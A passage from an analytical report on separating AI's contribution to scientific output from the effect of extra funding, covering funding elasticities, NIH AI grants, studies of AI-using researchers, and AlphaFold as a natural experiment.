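This is the growth identity with the budget as the only input. The budget already includes staff and compute, so adding them separately would count them twice. A result of 1.2 means a 20 percent gain from AI, and a result below 1 means a loss. When output has grown, AI's share of the growth is 1 − e × ln R / ln Q.

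The list of resources should include staff time, failed attempts, and computing at its market price, even if a company gave it away. Errors in this list can make AI appear to have an effect when it had none. Direct costs pay for a project itself, and indirect costs pay for the university's buildings and administration. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return* puts the total at about $1.50 for each dollar of direct costs. Suppose an AI project and an ordinary one each cost $900,000 in total and publish equally, but the AI project's records show only its $600,000 of direct costs. The AI project then appears to have used two thirds of the money. If the elasticity of output with respect to funding is 0.3, the missing costs would look like a 13 percent gain from AI.

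Sattari, Bae and colleagues (2022), in *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output*, found that the largest effects of NIH money were on papers that did not include the lead investigator. An analyst who counts every paper from an AI team, but only the leader's papers in the comparison group, will therefore mistake a difference in counting for an effect of AI. For the same reason, studies that follow only the grant applicant probably understate the effect of funding.

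### Four baselines and when to use them

The marginal grant is the right baseline for a single laboratory that won extra money while total science funding stayed the same. A university might use it to check whether its new AI group has done more than a group with an ordinary grant of the same size. The elasticities for this baseline come from comparisons of applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff, and from studies of individual researchers' budgets.

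For a national program that spends new money, the effect of a change to a whole budget is the better guide, because it also includes the effects of spillovers and training. The elasticities come from studies of whole fields or universities.

When the choice is between methods, as when a supercomputing center divides its machine time between simulation and neural networks, the right baseline is what the same compute would have produced without AI. Elasticities are a poor way to estimate this because they range from about 0.15 in computer vision, where every model already used AI, to about 1.2 for researchers who were short of supercomputer time. With five times the compute, that range implies anywhere from 1.3 to 7 times the output. It is better to run the best older method on the same machines and compare it with the AI method at equal accuracy.

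A funder deciding what to support next should compare an AI project with the best alternative use of the money, which is usually the most demanding baseline. On Jacob and Lefgren's figures, the $1.7 million in an average NIH research grant would pay for at least 11 postdoctoral fellowships. At 0.86 extra papers each, the fellowships would add more than nine papers, compared with about one from the research grant. The true gap is smaller, because rejected grant applicants often found other money and because fellows work in laboratories that research grants pay for. Still, an AI project that produces more than an ordinary research grant could easily produce less than a fellowship program for the same money.

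There may also be better uses of the same resources that no funder has tried. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) surveyed American researchers and inferred how productive they think they are from what they would give up for more resources. The estimated productivity was very unevenly distributed, and dividing the current budget more efficiently could be worth billions of dollars. But a funder would first have to identify the most productive scientists, and the study concludes that better ways of doing so would be valuable. A fair baseline is therefore the best use the funder could have chosen with the information it had.

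### Converting grants and budget changes into elasticities

To get an elasticity from a study, divide the logarithm of the output ratio by the logarithm of the funding ratio:

e = ln(output ratio) / ln(funding ratio)

The output ratio is usually easy to find, but the funding ratio often is not, because most studies of grants record only who won. The elasticity of 0.1 for Jacob and Lefgren's NIH grants rests on the assumption that a grant doubles a laboratory's budget. If rejected applicants replaced 80 percent of the missing money (an invented figure), winners would have had only 2 / 1.8 ≈ 1.11 times as much as losers, and the same 7 percent gain in papers would give an elasticity of 0.64.

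The choice between 0.1 and 0.64 depends on what the analyst knows about the AI laboratory's funding. If R compares total budgets, it already includes any replacement money, so a value near 0.64 is appropriate. If the analyst knows only that one laboratory won a grant and another did not, the losing laboratory has probably found other money, so 0.1 is the better guide.

Some studies can't be used to estimate how much research a given amount of money produces. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) estimates the effect of National Science Foundation grants on education researchers. Its coefficients for publications are 0.071 to 0.079 in four divisions of the agency, and it finds no gain in citations per paper or in the standing of the journals. But it compares researchers before and after a grant, whatever the grant's size. Fieldhouse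 and Mertens's 0.11 doesn't apply to one program's papers either, because it describes the whole business economy.

*Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* (Mairesse, Pezzoni and colleagues, 2018) uses the grant records of 240 researchers at a small, highly selective American university from 2000 to 2010. It credits a paper to a grant if the researcher wrote it with a student or postdoctoral researcher whom the grant paid. A grant that was 10 percent larger led to about 4.3 percent more papers, but fewer papers were credited to a grant when the researcher had more money from other grants. A 10 percent larger total budget therefore led to only about 3.3 percent more papers. Their average journal impact was about 1.1 percent lower, so total output weighted by journal impact rose by only about 2.2 percent, an elasticity of 0.22. These scientists were unusually successful, and the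 results are preliminary.

*The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Rosenbloom, Ginther and colleagues, 2015) followed chemistry at 147 American universities from 1990 to 2009. An extra $1 million in research spending was associated with about 6.3 more papers the next year. In the 1990s the average university in the sample spent $8.0 million a year on chemistry research and published 120 papers, so a 12.5 percent increase in spending was associated with a 5.3 percent increase in papers, an elasticity of 0.42. In the 2000s, when spending and output were both higher, the same 6.3 papers per $1 million implies an elasticity of 0.33.

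Universities with promising chemists may attract more money, so Rosenbloom and colleagues also estimated the effect using only the part of chemistry funding that varied with a university's enrollment and its mathematics and physics funding. The estimated gain tripled to 19 papers per extra $1 million of federal money, an elasticity of 0.63 to 0.82. It drops to between 5 and 9 papers when they analyze the most research-intensive universities and the rest separately, so much of the effect comes from differences between the two groups, which makes the higher estimate less reliable.

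Azoulay and colleagues' patent study implies an elasticity of 0.44, which is also based on measured budgets. An extra $10 million would have raised the average research area's funding by 21 percent.

| Study | Change in money | Change in output | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob and Lefgren, if a grant doubles the budget | +100 percent | +7 percent papers | 0.1 |
| Jacob and Lefgren, if losers replace 80 percent | +11 percent | +7 percent papers | 0.6 |
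| Mairesse and colleagues, a researcher's whole budget | +10 percent | +3.3 percent papers | 0.33 |
| Rosenbloom and colleagues, ordinary regression | +9 to 12.5 percent | +3 to 5 percent papers | 0.33 to 0.42 |
| Rosenbloom and colleagues, federal money | +14 to 19 percent | +9 to 16 percent papers | 0.63 to 0.82 |
| Azoulay and colleagues, research areas | +21 percent | +9 percent patents | 0.44 |
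| Babina and colleagues, budget cuts | −14 percent | −15 percent papers | 1.1 |

The estimate for budget cuts is the least certain. For papers, the margin of error on the elasticity runs from 0.3 to 2.1. The estimate may not apply to budget increases, because a laboratory can lose a trained team much faster than it can build one. The effects were also confined to researchers without a recent award, who needed new money when the cut came.

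Elasticities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 cover most of this range. An elasticity of 1 is possible for a whole field and is worth adding when a program is large enough to change its field.

### The NIH's AI projects

On average, the NIH gives slightly larger awards to AI projects than to others. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research*, examined 58,746 projects from fiscal year 2025. They had a language model read each project's title, abstract and key terms, and classify it as an AI project only if AI played a substantive part. The 9,363 AI projects, 15.9 percent of the total, received an average of $675,129, which is 13.4 percent more than the $595,135 average for the others.

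With R = 1.134, the extra money alone should raise output by 1.3 percent at an elasticity of 0.1, by 3.8 percent at 0.3 and by 9.2 percent at 0.7. Nananukul and Kejriwal did not measure output. If the AI projects turn out to publish 10 percent more papers than the others, money could explain anywhere from an eighth of the difference to nearly all of it, leaving a gain of between 8.6 and 0.7 percent for AI. If they publish twice as many, the extra money will hardly matter, because even at an elasticity of 0.7 they will have published 1.83 times as many papers after adjusting for it.

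The premium may be misleading because it compares raw averages and ignores the type of grant, the institute and the disease. AI projects that integrate data averaged $815,884, and some of these probably build databases for many laboratories. Comparing AI projects with others of the same grant type would be fairer, and R might then be close to 1. The NIH's recent practice of paying several years of a grant at once could also inflate the premium if a larger share of AI projects than of other projects were new in 2025. Some "non-AI" projects surely use chatbots or other AI tools that their abstracts don't mention.

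Part of any real premium may go to getting scientists to move into AI. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used NIH data to show that it takes a great deal of money to get scientists to work on even slightly different topics. (The elasticity in the title is scientists' willingness to change topics, not output per dollar.) If some of the premium covers switching, less of it reaches the research, and 1.134 is too high. But Myers also found that targeted grants attract more productive scientists, who may more than make up for the extra cost. In that case AI projects would do better partly because of who runs them, and adjusting for money would not remove the difference.

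The baseline is harder to beat if it is the best other use of the money. The premium cost the NIH about $750 million, enough for roughly 1,260 more projects of the average non-AI size. If those projects were 9 to 19 percent less productive per dollar than regular ones, like the extra stimulus projects in Park and colleagues' study, they would publish 11 to 12 percent as many papers as 9,363 ordinary projects. AI projects would have to outperform ordinary ones by about that much for the premium to be the better use of the money. This threshold is probably somewhat too high, since researchers would have written some of those papers without the NIH's money.

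### A program that triples its spending

Suppose a program adopts AI, raises its spending from $10 million to $30 million a year and doubles its output. Each dollar now buys a third less output than before, but tripling a budget rarely triples output, even without AI.

| Elasticity | Output expected without AI | Resource-adjusted effect | AI's share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.12 times | 1.79 | 84 percent |
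| 0.3 | 1.39 times | 1.44 | 52 percent |
| 0.7 | 2.16 times | 0.93 | −11 percent |
| 1 | 3 times | 0.67 | −58 percent |

The estimated effect of AI ranges from a large gain to a loss, depending on which published elasticity is used. With an elasticity of 0.3, the program produces 1.44 times what the same money would have produced without AI, spent on more people and more of the usual equipment. With an elasticity of 0.7, it produces 7 percent less than that baseline.

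The break-even elasticity, ln Q / ln R, is useful to report because it is the value at which AI's effect disappears. For this program, which doubled its output on three times the money, it is ln 2 / ln 3 ≈ 0.63. If tripling budgets in this field normally doubles output, AI should get no credit. If Mairesse and colleagues' 0.33 is right, AI should get about half. Had the program doubled its output on 1.5 times the money, the break-even elasticity would be 1.7, and almost nobody could attribute the whole gain to money.

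### A test on chemistry before modern AI

The procedure can be tested on a period when AI played almost no part. Between 1990 and 2009, according to Rosenbloom and colleagues, chemistry research spending at the 147 universities they studied rose by nearly 70 percent after inflation. The number of faculty hardly changed, but publications rose 2.7-fold. For that increase in spending, an elasticity of 0.3 predicts 1.17 times the output, and 0.7 predicts 1.45 times. The procedure would therefore have given an "AI effect" of a factor of 1.8 to 2.3.

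Part of that increase occurred because the publication database more than doubled the number of chemistry journals it covered. Papers in the journals it had covered since 1990 increased by about 80 percent, which still leaves a factor of 1.2 to 1.5 unexplained. Rosenbloom and colleagues suggest that personal computers, automated data collection and the internet made chemists more efficient, or that pressure to publish led them to put less into each paper.

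An analyst can correct for such trends by dividing the program's growth by the growth of similar programs that had steady budgets and no AI. If output at those programs rose by 10 percent, the hypothetical program's growth falls from a factor of 2 to 1.82, and its resource-adjusted effect falls from 1.44 to 1.31 at an elasticity of 0.3.

Timing can bias the result against AI. Rosenbloom and colleagues cite work by the economist David Popp on energy research, where papers can appear up to ten years after the funding. A program that tripled its budget two years ago should not yet be expected to show the full return on the money, with or without AI.

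### Company money

Most of these elasticities come from universities that rely on public grants, and companies may get more or less from a dollar. Companies can buy equipment and hire faster, but they also keep many results secret. The source of the money also affects what researchers produce. In Babina and colleagues' data, researchers published less and patented more when private money replaced federal money. Of the patents owned by private firms, over 40 percent belonged to the company that had funded the research, compared with the 1.6 percent expected by chance. A company-funded AI program could therefore look weak if judged by papers and strong if judged by patents because of its funding rather than its use of AI.

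The analyst should choose a measure that suits the funder's goal and use it for both sides of the comparison, with elasticities from companies where they exist. These elasticities vary widely, for example between young and old firms in Howell's study. Where no suitable estimate exists, the analyst can still calculate the break-even elasticity from the company's own figures alone. If a company spends ten times as much as before and doubles its output, the break-even elasticity is 0.3, and AI gets credit only if the elasticity for money alone would have been lower.

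### Very large budgets

Any elasticity below 1 implies diminishing returns, since doubling a budget then less than doubles output. Several studies by NIH officials, reviewed by Mairesse and colleagues, suggest that the elasticity itself also falls as budgets grow. Jeremy Berg found that productivity began to decline once a researcher's funding exceeded $600,000 to $750,000 a year, and his successor Jon Lorsch and colleagues found no further rise in publications beyond $300,000. *Big Science vs. Little Science*, a study of Canadian researchers, found no such plateau, but their grants were far below Berg's threshold. Marginal Revolution's *Is NIH funding seeing diminishing returns?* (2018) quotes a study in which less prestigious institutions published 65 percent more papers per dollar than prestigious ones, whose awards were 50 percent larger.

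Mairesse and colleagues fairly object that the NIH analyses ignore differences in researchers' ability. But strong researchers tend to attract more money, which should make large budgets look more productive than they are, so differences in ability can't easily explain a plateau in output. A better explanation might be that large budgets go to expensive kinds of research, such as clinical studies. Among the 240 researchers they studied, Mairesse and colleagues saw no sign that more money eventually reduces output.

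If returns fall off at large budgets, AI deserves more credit. Suppose the elasticity in the program above is 0.3 as the budget grows from $10 million to $20 million, and 0.1 from $20 million to $30 million. The expected output without AI is then 2^0.3 × 1.5^0.1 ≈ 1.28 times the original, and the resource-adjusted effect rises from 1.44 to 1.56. Since a lower elasticity always increases AI's estimated effect when spending has grown, an analyst should choose the range of elasticities before seeing the results.

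### Money taken from other science

The resource-adjusted effect leaves out the output lost by any research that gave up the money, but the same elasticities can be used to estimate that loss. Suppose the program's extra $20 million comes from 20 other programs that each had $10 million and the same original output as this one, so each loses 10 percent of its budget. With an elasticity of 0.3, each loses 3.1 percent of its output, and together they lose 0.62 times one program's original output. The AI program has gained 1 times that output, so science gains 0.38 overall. With an elasticity of 0.7, the other programs lose 1.42 and science loses 0.42 overall.

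When AI attracts money that would not otherwise have gone to research, such as venture capital that would have financed shops or apartments, there is no lost research to deduct from AI's contribution. A deduction is needed for the $5 billion for AI that the White House plans to take from other science agencies.

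## Papers and grants that use AI compared with those that do not

Estimating AI's effect after accounting for resources requires knowing how much more AI users produced and how much more they spent. Several large studies measure the first by comparing researchers who use AI with researchers who don't, in one case across 41 million papers. Most of these studies have no data on budgets, staff or computing, so the credibility of each gain depends on what else the comparison holds constant.

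### Detecting AI use from text

Few authors report their use of AI consistently, so researchers infer it from the text of papers. Some look for AI used as a research method, such as a neural network that classifies medical scans. Others look for signs that a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, helped write the paper.

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for papers that use AI as a method. (They are a different team from the Hao and colleagues who studied GPUs.) They trained BERT, an early language model, to recognize AI research from titles and abstracts, using papers from AI journals and conferences as examples. It flagged 310,957 (0.75 percent) of 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology.

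Experts labeled 1,320 papers to test BERT, which had an F1 score of 0.875. F1 combines the share of flagged papers that really use AI with the share of AI papers that the model finds, and a perfect score is 1. A random sample of 1,320 papers would contain only about ten that use AI, so the test sample was probably richer in AI papers than science as a whole. Small error rates matter more when AI papers are rare. If BERT wrongly flagged one in 1,000 papers that don't use AI, that would be about 41,000 papers, or 13 percent of all those it flagged.

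Researchers detect a language model's help with writing by counting words. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) took abstracts from before the release of ChatGPT as examples of human writing and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite them. They compared how often each word occurred in the two sets. Suppose a word occurs in 1 percent of human sentences, 5 percent of rewritten ones and 1.4 percent of the sentences in new abstracts. If nothing else has changed, a language model wrote or revised 10 percent of the new sentences, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. In practice, the method combines evidence from many words.

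Word counts miss scientists who use AI only to write code or analyze data, and those who heavily edit the AI's text. Some AI users therefore end up in the comparison group, which shrinks the measured effect.

### The threefold gap

Researchers who had published at least one AI paper published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who had published none, and received 4.84 times as many citations. In physics, AI users received 183 citations a year and others received 51, according to Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026).

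Counting scientists as AI users if at least one of their papers used AI creates part of this gap by itself. Suppose AI did nothing for productivity, and every paper had the same 0.75 percent chance of using it. A scientist with 30 papers would have a 1 − 0.9925³⁰ ≈ 20 percent chance of counting as an AI user, and a scientist with three papers about a 2 percent chance. The AI users would still have published far more papers on average.

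An earlier version of the study reported a 67 percent gap in papers. Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025), in *Can GenAI Improve Academic Performance?*, criticized that version for comparing simple averages without adjusting for year, field or the researchers' characteristics. The later version includes a check limited to researchers who had published every year for at least five years. In that group, AI users published 2.4 times as many papers as others, so people who published briefly and left science explain only part of the gap.

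In the second, more informative check, Hao and colleagues matched 11,019 scientists who first used AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who had a similar early record but never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users were publishing 9.6 percent more papers a year and receiving 24 percent more citations. The gap in papers was about a twentieth of the gap in the original comparison.

Even 9.6 percent may be too high, because the comparison group consists of people who never used AI. Scientists who stayed in research and published a lot had more chances to use it eventually, so the group is left with less productive scientists. The match also covers early publications and citations but not funding. Two young chemists with identical records could diverge in their fourth year because one joined a rich laboratory that also used AI. Hao and colleagues conclude from the match that AI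 itself contributes to the advantage, though they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

### Before and after adopting a language model

Kusumegi and colleagues studied 2.1 million manuscripts posted between January 2018 and June 2024 to three online archives: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science). They dated each author's adoption of language models to the first manuscript with clear signs of AI writing, and compared the author's output before and after that date with the output of similar authors who showed no such signs. Adopters posted 36 percent more manuscripts on arXiv, 53 percent more on bioRxiv and 60 percent more on SSRN.

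The comparison uses author fixed effects, which compare each author's productivity with that author's own baseline. This removes the influence of anything that stays the same, such as talent, native language or a permanent job at a rich university. A new grant, a new assistant or a project reaching the writing stage can still affect the result if it comes at about the time the author starts using AI.

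The writing stage is the biggest worry because the adoption date is the date of a manuscript. A biologist who ran experiments from 2020 to 2022 and wrote them up in 2023 would show a burst of manuscripts and the first signs of AI writing together, even if AI had saved no time. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say their design does not identify cause and effect, but the gains persisted when they changed the detection method and its threshold.

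Their best evidence that the language models mattered is that some groups of adopters gained more than others. On SSRN, output rose by 89 percent among adopters with Asian names at Asian institutions and by 46 percent among those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. On arXiv, the increases were 43 and 24 percent. Help with English should matter most to people who write it as a second language, and new grants would not obviously produce the same pattern. However, names are a crude guide to someone's native language.

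Filimonovic and colleagues tried to deal with selection more directly. They studied authors in social science and psychology from 2021 to 2024 and looked for words that had become at least three times as common in titles and abstracts after ChatGPT's release. They counted anyone whose use of these words had risen as an AI user. They then matched 8,120 users with 24,360 non-users by earlier output, the standing of the journals they published in, career length, gender, field and country. Without matching, the two groups' output had followed different trends even before ChatGPT's release, which is direct evidence of selection. After matching, the users still published more. However, some of those counted as users may only have picked up the vocabulary from their colleagues.

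### Better papers or only more of them

A fluent, complex style used to be a weak sign of good research. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex prose went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference for manuscripts without signs of AI writing, but a lower chance for AI-assisted ones. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine learning conference showed the same reversal. So some of the extra manuscripts are probably weak research in polished English.

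Filimonovic and colleagues found a small rise in the average standing of the journals that AI users published in. Hao and colleagues found that papers that use AI as a method receive almost twice as many citations a year as other papers. They compared AI with nanotechnology to see whether any fashionable technology would do as well. Nanotechnology papers eventually fell back to the citation rates of other work, while AI papers kept their lead. But nanotechnology's boom is older, and old AI papers still collect citations from the current surge of new ones, so their lead could shrink when the surge ends.

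AI papers also scored lower on disruption, a measure of whether later work cites a paper instead of the research it built on. They tend to extend existing lines of research more than they start new ones. They also cover a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues converted papers into points in a space where similar papers lie close together, and found that samples of 1,000 AI papers spread 4.6 percent less from their center than samples of other papers. AI use was most common in topics whose papers mention data most often, and this link has strengthened with each generation of AI. Large datasets are expensive to build, so part of AI's advantage in those topics may come from money that funders spent years earlier.

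Language models may have the opposite effect on what scientists read. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot based on GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. Kusumegi and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare people who reached arXiv through Bing with those who came through Google. After the change, Bing users opened books 26 percent more often than Google users did, and they opened newer and less-cited papers. Money can hardly explain this result, since the chatbot changed nobody's budget. But the change in reading may or may not lead to more discoveries.

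### Language models in grant proposals

*The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares grant proposals by the same investigator, holding the field, the year and the amount of money constant. It estimates the use of language models from word counts. The data include confidential proposals from two large American universities, about 4,100 to the NIH and 1,600 to the National Science Foundation, some of which were rejected. They also include the public abstracts of some 131,000 awards and the resulting papers.

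At the NIH, an investigator's proposals with high language-model use (75th percentile) were about 4 percentage points more likely to win funding than those with low use (25th percentile). Funded projects with high use produced about 5 percent more papers in their first year or two. The extra papers were mostly ordinary ones, with no reliable gain among the most cited 5 percent. At the National Science Foundation, language-model use made no detectable difference to funding or output.

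The higher chance of funding benefits the applicant but not science as a whole, because an applicant who wins through better prose takes the place of another. The 5 percent gain in papers is closer to an effect adjusted for resources, because it compares grants of the same size.

Proposals with more AI writing also resembled recently funded projects more closely. Among funded proposals, those with high AI use ranked 4 or 5 places out of 100 lower for distinctiveness. To check whether this came only from similar wording, Qian and colleagues had a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021. The rewriting hardly changed how distinctive they were, so the ideas themselves had probably become more alike. But Qian and colleagues point out that investigators may use a language model more often for their safer proposals. Safe proposals may also win funding more often and yield papers sooner.

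The gain of 5 percent is far below the 36 to 60 percent in Kusumegi and colleagues' data. Qian and colleagues suggest that language models speed up writing more than research, which still depends on collecting data, running experiments and coordinating people. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because signs of AI in a proposal don't show whether the team later used AI in the laboratory or to write its papers. The effect of using AI throughout a project could therefore be larger than 5 percent.

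### How much of the gain money could explain

Among papers that cite foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many AI tools, those with funding are more likely to use or adapt one, according to *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026). They sorted 104,226 such papers from 2018 to 2025 by whether they only mention a model, use one as it is or adapt one, and identified funders from the acknowledgments. Among papers with no identified funding, 13 percent adapted a model and about 17 percent used one as it was. Funded papers were 5 to 6 percentage points more likely to adapt a model and 3 to 6 points more likely to use one.

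The link between funding and adapting a model is too weak to account for large gains in output. By these figures, about 60 percent of the papers that adapt a model had funding, against about 50 percent of the rest. Estimates of how much a grant raises output range from 7 percent, in Jacob and Lefgren's study of the NIH, to 57 percent, in Adda and colleagues' higher estimate for Norway. At those rates, the difference in funding would make the first group only 1 to 4 percent more productive.

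This calculation counts whether a paper had funding, not how much. Acknowledgments also leave out companies' internal budgets, and many papers acknowledge nobody. Papers with a co-author from industry were 2.7 percentage points more likely to adapt a model even after Trišović and Sivaloganathan accounted for funding and model size, perhaps because these co-authors bring engineering skill that grants don't record. Hardware donations and supercomputer time were also associated with adapting models, and Bianchini and colleagues found that AI papers were most novel when they also used a supercomputer.

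We can also calculate how much extra money would explain each gain if AI had contributed nothing. The output ratio Q would then equal R^e, where R is the resource ratio and e is the elasticity, so R = Q^(1/e). The table uses the middle and high elasticities for research money, 0.3 and 0.7.

| Comparison | Extra papers | Budget ratio needed, elasticity 0.3 | Budget ratio needed, elasticity 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
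| Hao and colleagues, all researchers | 202 percent | 40 | 4.9 |
| Hao and colleagues, matched early careers | 9.6 percent | 1.36 | 1.14 |
| Kusumegi and colleagues, arXiv | 36 percent | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Kusumegi and colleagues, bioRxiv | 53 percent | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Kusumegi and colleagues, SSRN | 60 percent | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Qian and colleagues, NIH awards | 5 percent | 1.18 | 1.07 |

Money cannot explain the threefold gap, since few AI users have five times the budget of their colleagues, let alone 40 times. The matched comparison suggests that differences in ability, career length and field explain most of it.

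Money could explain much of the matched gain of 9.6 percent. The NIH's AI projects received 13.4 percent more money than its other projects in 2025, according to Nananukul and Kejriwal. If Hao and colleagues' AI users had a similar advantage, it would account for between two fifths of the gain and nearly all of it. Hao and colleagues tested the role of funding using 31 million funding acknowledgments, and found that topics where funders favored AI papers did not have more AI research. That result helps explain why AI spreads in some topics and not others, but it doesn't show whether AI users have more money than other scientists working on the same topic.

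Extra funding is unlikely to explain Kusumegi and colleagues' results. Adopters' budgets would have had to grow to between 1.6 and 4.8 times their earlier size, relative to those of similar authors, in the 19 months between ChatGPT's release and the end of the data, and most of the resulting papers would still have come later. Language models also cost little to use, so adopters did not need a grant to start. The timing of adoption and the quality of the extra manuscripts are more serious objections.

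Differences in resources may matter less for recent AI than for older AI. In Trišović and Sivaloganathan's data, the share of papers that adapted a model fell from 17.0 percent in 2018–2022 to 14.9 percent in 2023–2025, while the share that used a model without adapting it rose from 17.8 to 21.4 percent. A laboratory can use a ready-made model without the chips and engineers needed to adapt one.

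### Funded and rejected proposals with their budgets

The most suitable data for separating the effect of AI from that of money come from a single large international funding agency. Hosseinioun, Uzzi and Fosse (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, obtained its funded and rejected research proposals, with detailed budgets and team makeup. They used keywords and a language model to identify which projects planned to use AI, what kind and for what purpose, and linked the projects to their later publications.

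Applicants state their plans before they have results, so this design doesn't count scientists as AI users simply because they publish many papers, which was the counting problem behind the threefold gap. Researchers can use the budgets to compare projects that cost the same, and the rejected proposals to help separate the effect of AI from the effect of the award. If projects with AI do better even among the rejected proposals, the agency's money can't be the reason.

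AI projects did modestly better in the short run, mostly among the best results. The larger changes were in how scientists organized the work. AI projects put more of their resources into people, had larger teams and took on a wider range of tasks. Hosseinioun and colleagues interpret this as a reorganization of research that has not yet made it more efficient. Economists have described a similar delay with other general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, whose full benefits came only after factories changed their layouts to suit it.

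Whether the modest gain survives an adjustment for resources depends on where the money for the larger teams came from. If AI projects cut equipment to hire people and cost the same overall, the whole gain can be attributed to AI. If they instead cost 10 percent more and produced 5 percent more (both figures are invented), the result depends on the elasticity of output with respect to spending. With an elasticity of 0.3, the extra money would explain 2.9 of the 5 percentage points. With an elasticity of 0.7, it would predict a gain of 6.9 percent, so the AI projects would have done worse than ordinary projects with the same budget.

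Hao and colleagues found that papers using AI had an average of 5.6 authors, compared with 6.9 for other papers, mostly because they had fewer junior scientists. A project that uses AI could still employ more people while having fewer authors on each paper. Authorship customs also differ between fields, which these simple averages don't account for.

The gains among the best results also seem to conflict with the evidence from the NIH, where the use of language models was associated with a larger number of ordinary papers but no reliable increase in highly cited ones. This may be because Qian and colleagues measured help with writing, whereas Hosseinioun and colleagues looked at projects that planned to use AI in the research itself. Help with writing lets a team publish results it might otherwise have left unpublished, but a new method may change what the team can find. The gains could also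 come from selection, if the most ambitious applicants were the ones who proposed to use AI.

Hosseinioun and colleagues expect the gains to grow. The tasks that expanded most in AI projects were coming up with ideas and running experiments, and language models are increasingly able to help with both.

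## AlphaFold as a natural experiment

The release of AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, allows a better test of AI's effect than comparing scientists who use AI with those who don't. AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's structure, the three-dimensional shape into which its chain of amino acids folds. The structure largely determines what the protein does in a cell and which drugs can act on it. Biologists can read the chain cheaply from DNA, but working out the structure by experiment takes months or years. In July 2021 DeepMind released the program and 365,000 predicted structures for free. By July 2022 it had published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, nearly every one known.

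*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) describes how little the field expected AlphaFold's accuracy. Since 1994, teams have competed to predict protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. The winners' average score rarely exceeded 40 out of 100 through 2016. The first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 reached nearly 90 in 2020, about the level the judges consider equal to an experimental result.

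Every laboratory, rich or poor, got the predictions on the same day, and no grant came with them. Rich laboratories can still do more with the predictions than poor ones, but how much new information a prediction added depended on the protein. The predictions added little for proteins whose structures experimenters had already solved, but were often the first structural models of the others. Economists can therefore compare proteins instead of scientists, which removes much of the selection bias.

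### Research on proteins without a known structure

Hill and Stein used SwissProt, a database in which biologists list about 570,000 of the more important proteins and the main papers on each. Before the release, 8 percent of these proteins had been solved, meaning they had an experimental structure. They used difference-in-differences to compare papers on solved and unsolved proteins from 2017 to 2024, leaving out papers that reported structures. Solved proteins had 9 to 18 times as many papers each, so the study compared growth rates, which had been similar in the two groups before the release.

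After the release, papers on proteins with previously unsolved structures rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to papers on solved ones, depending on how one counts a paper about several proteins. By 2024 the gain was 35 to 40 percent. For instance, biologists studying fertilization got the structure of Tmem81, a protein whose role in reproduction was unknown, from AlphaFold. This led them to the group of three sperm proteins that an egg recognizes.

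These gains are relative, and the total number of papers may have grown much less. After 2021, the number of recorded papers fell by 39 percent for solved proteins and 26 percent for unsolved ones, probably because SwissProt's curators take years to add recent papers. Before the release, about 44 percent of the papers concerned unsolved proteins. If scientists only switched proteins and wrote no more papers overall, a relative gain of 22 percent would mean about 11 percent more papers on unsolved proteins and 9 percent fewer on solved ones. Part of the gain could also be an artifact if curators add papers on little-known proteins sooner.

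Hill and Stein checked whether AlphaFold was the cause by counting citations. By 2024 about 2 percent of all protein papers cited one of the main AlphaFold papers, and the rate was about 50 percent higher for unsolved proteins than for solved ones. That supports their conclusion, but if papers on unsolved proteins rose by 35 percent, the increase would account for about a quarter of them, and only about 2.5 percent cite AlphaFold. Either most users don't cite it, which Hill and Stein consider possible, or something else also drew scientists to these proteins. Research money could have done so, since the NIH has funded a program on neglected drug targets since 2014. But such a program should have made research on solved and unsolved proteins diverge before 2021, and it did not diverge.

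DeepMind made no predictions for chains shorter than 15 amino acids, so in a second test Hill and Stein compared unsolved proteins on either side of this technical limit. Research on the proteins with predictions rose about 14-fold relative to the others, but the margin of error for 2024 runs from 2-fold to 200-fold. The direction of the effect agrees with the main result, but its size is too uncertain to use.

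Early drug research showed no such shift. Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether a potential drug binds to a protein, and found a relative change of only 2 percent for unsolved proteins. The margin of error runs from a 22 percent fall to a 34 percent rise, so a gain as large as the one in basic research is still possible. The data also omit most tests done inside drug companies. If there was no gain, the most likely reason is that companies want evidence that a protein matters in a disease before they test drugs against it, and a structure alone does not provide that. A shortage of good targets is a less convincing explanation, because approved drugs act on only about 15 percent of the 4,500 or so proteins that the NIH program considers suitable.

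### Experiments continued at the same rate

Through early 2024, AlphaFold had not replaced many experiments. Laboratories kept adding structures to the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, at about the same rate as before AlphaFold's release, and leading journals published as many of them. Over 60 percent of the structures deposited near the end of the period relied on data collected after the release, so the steady rate was not due only to old projects.

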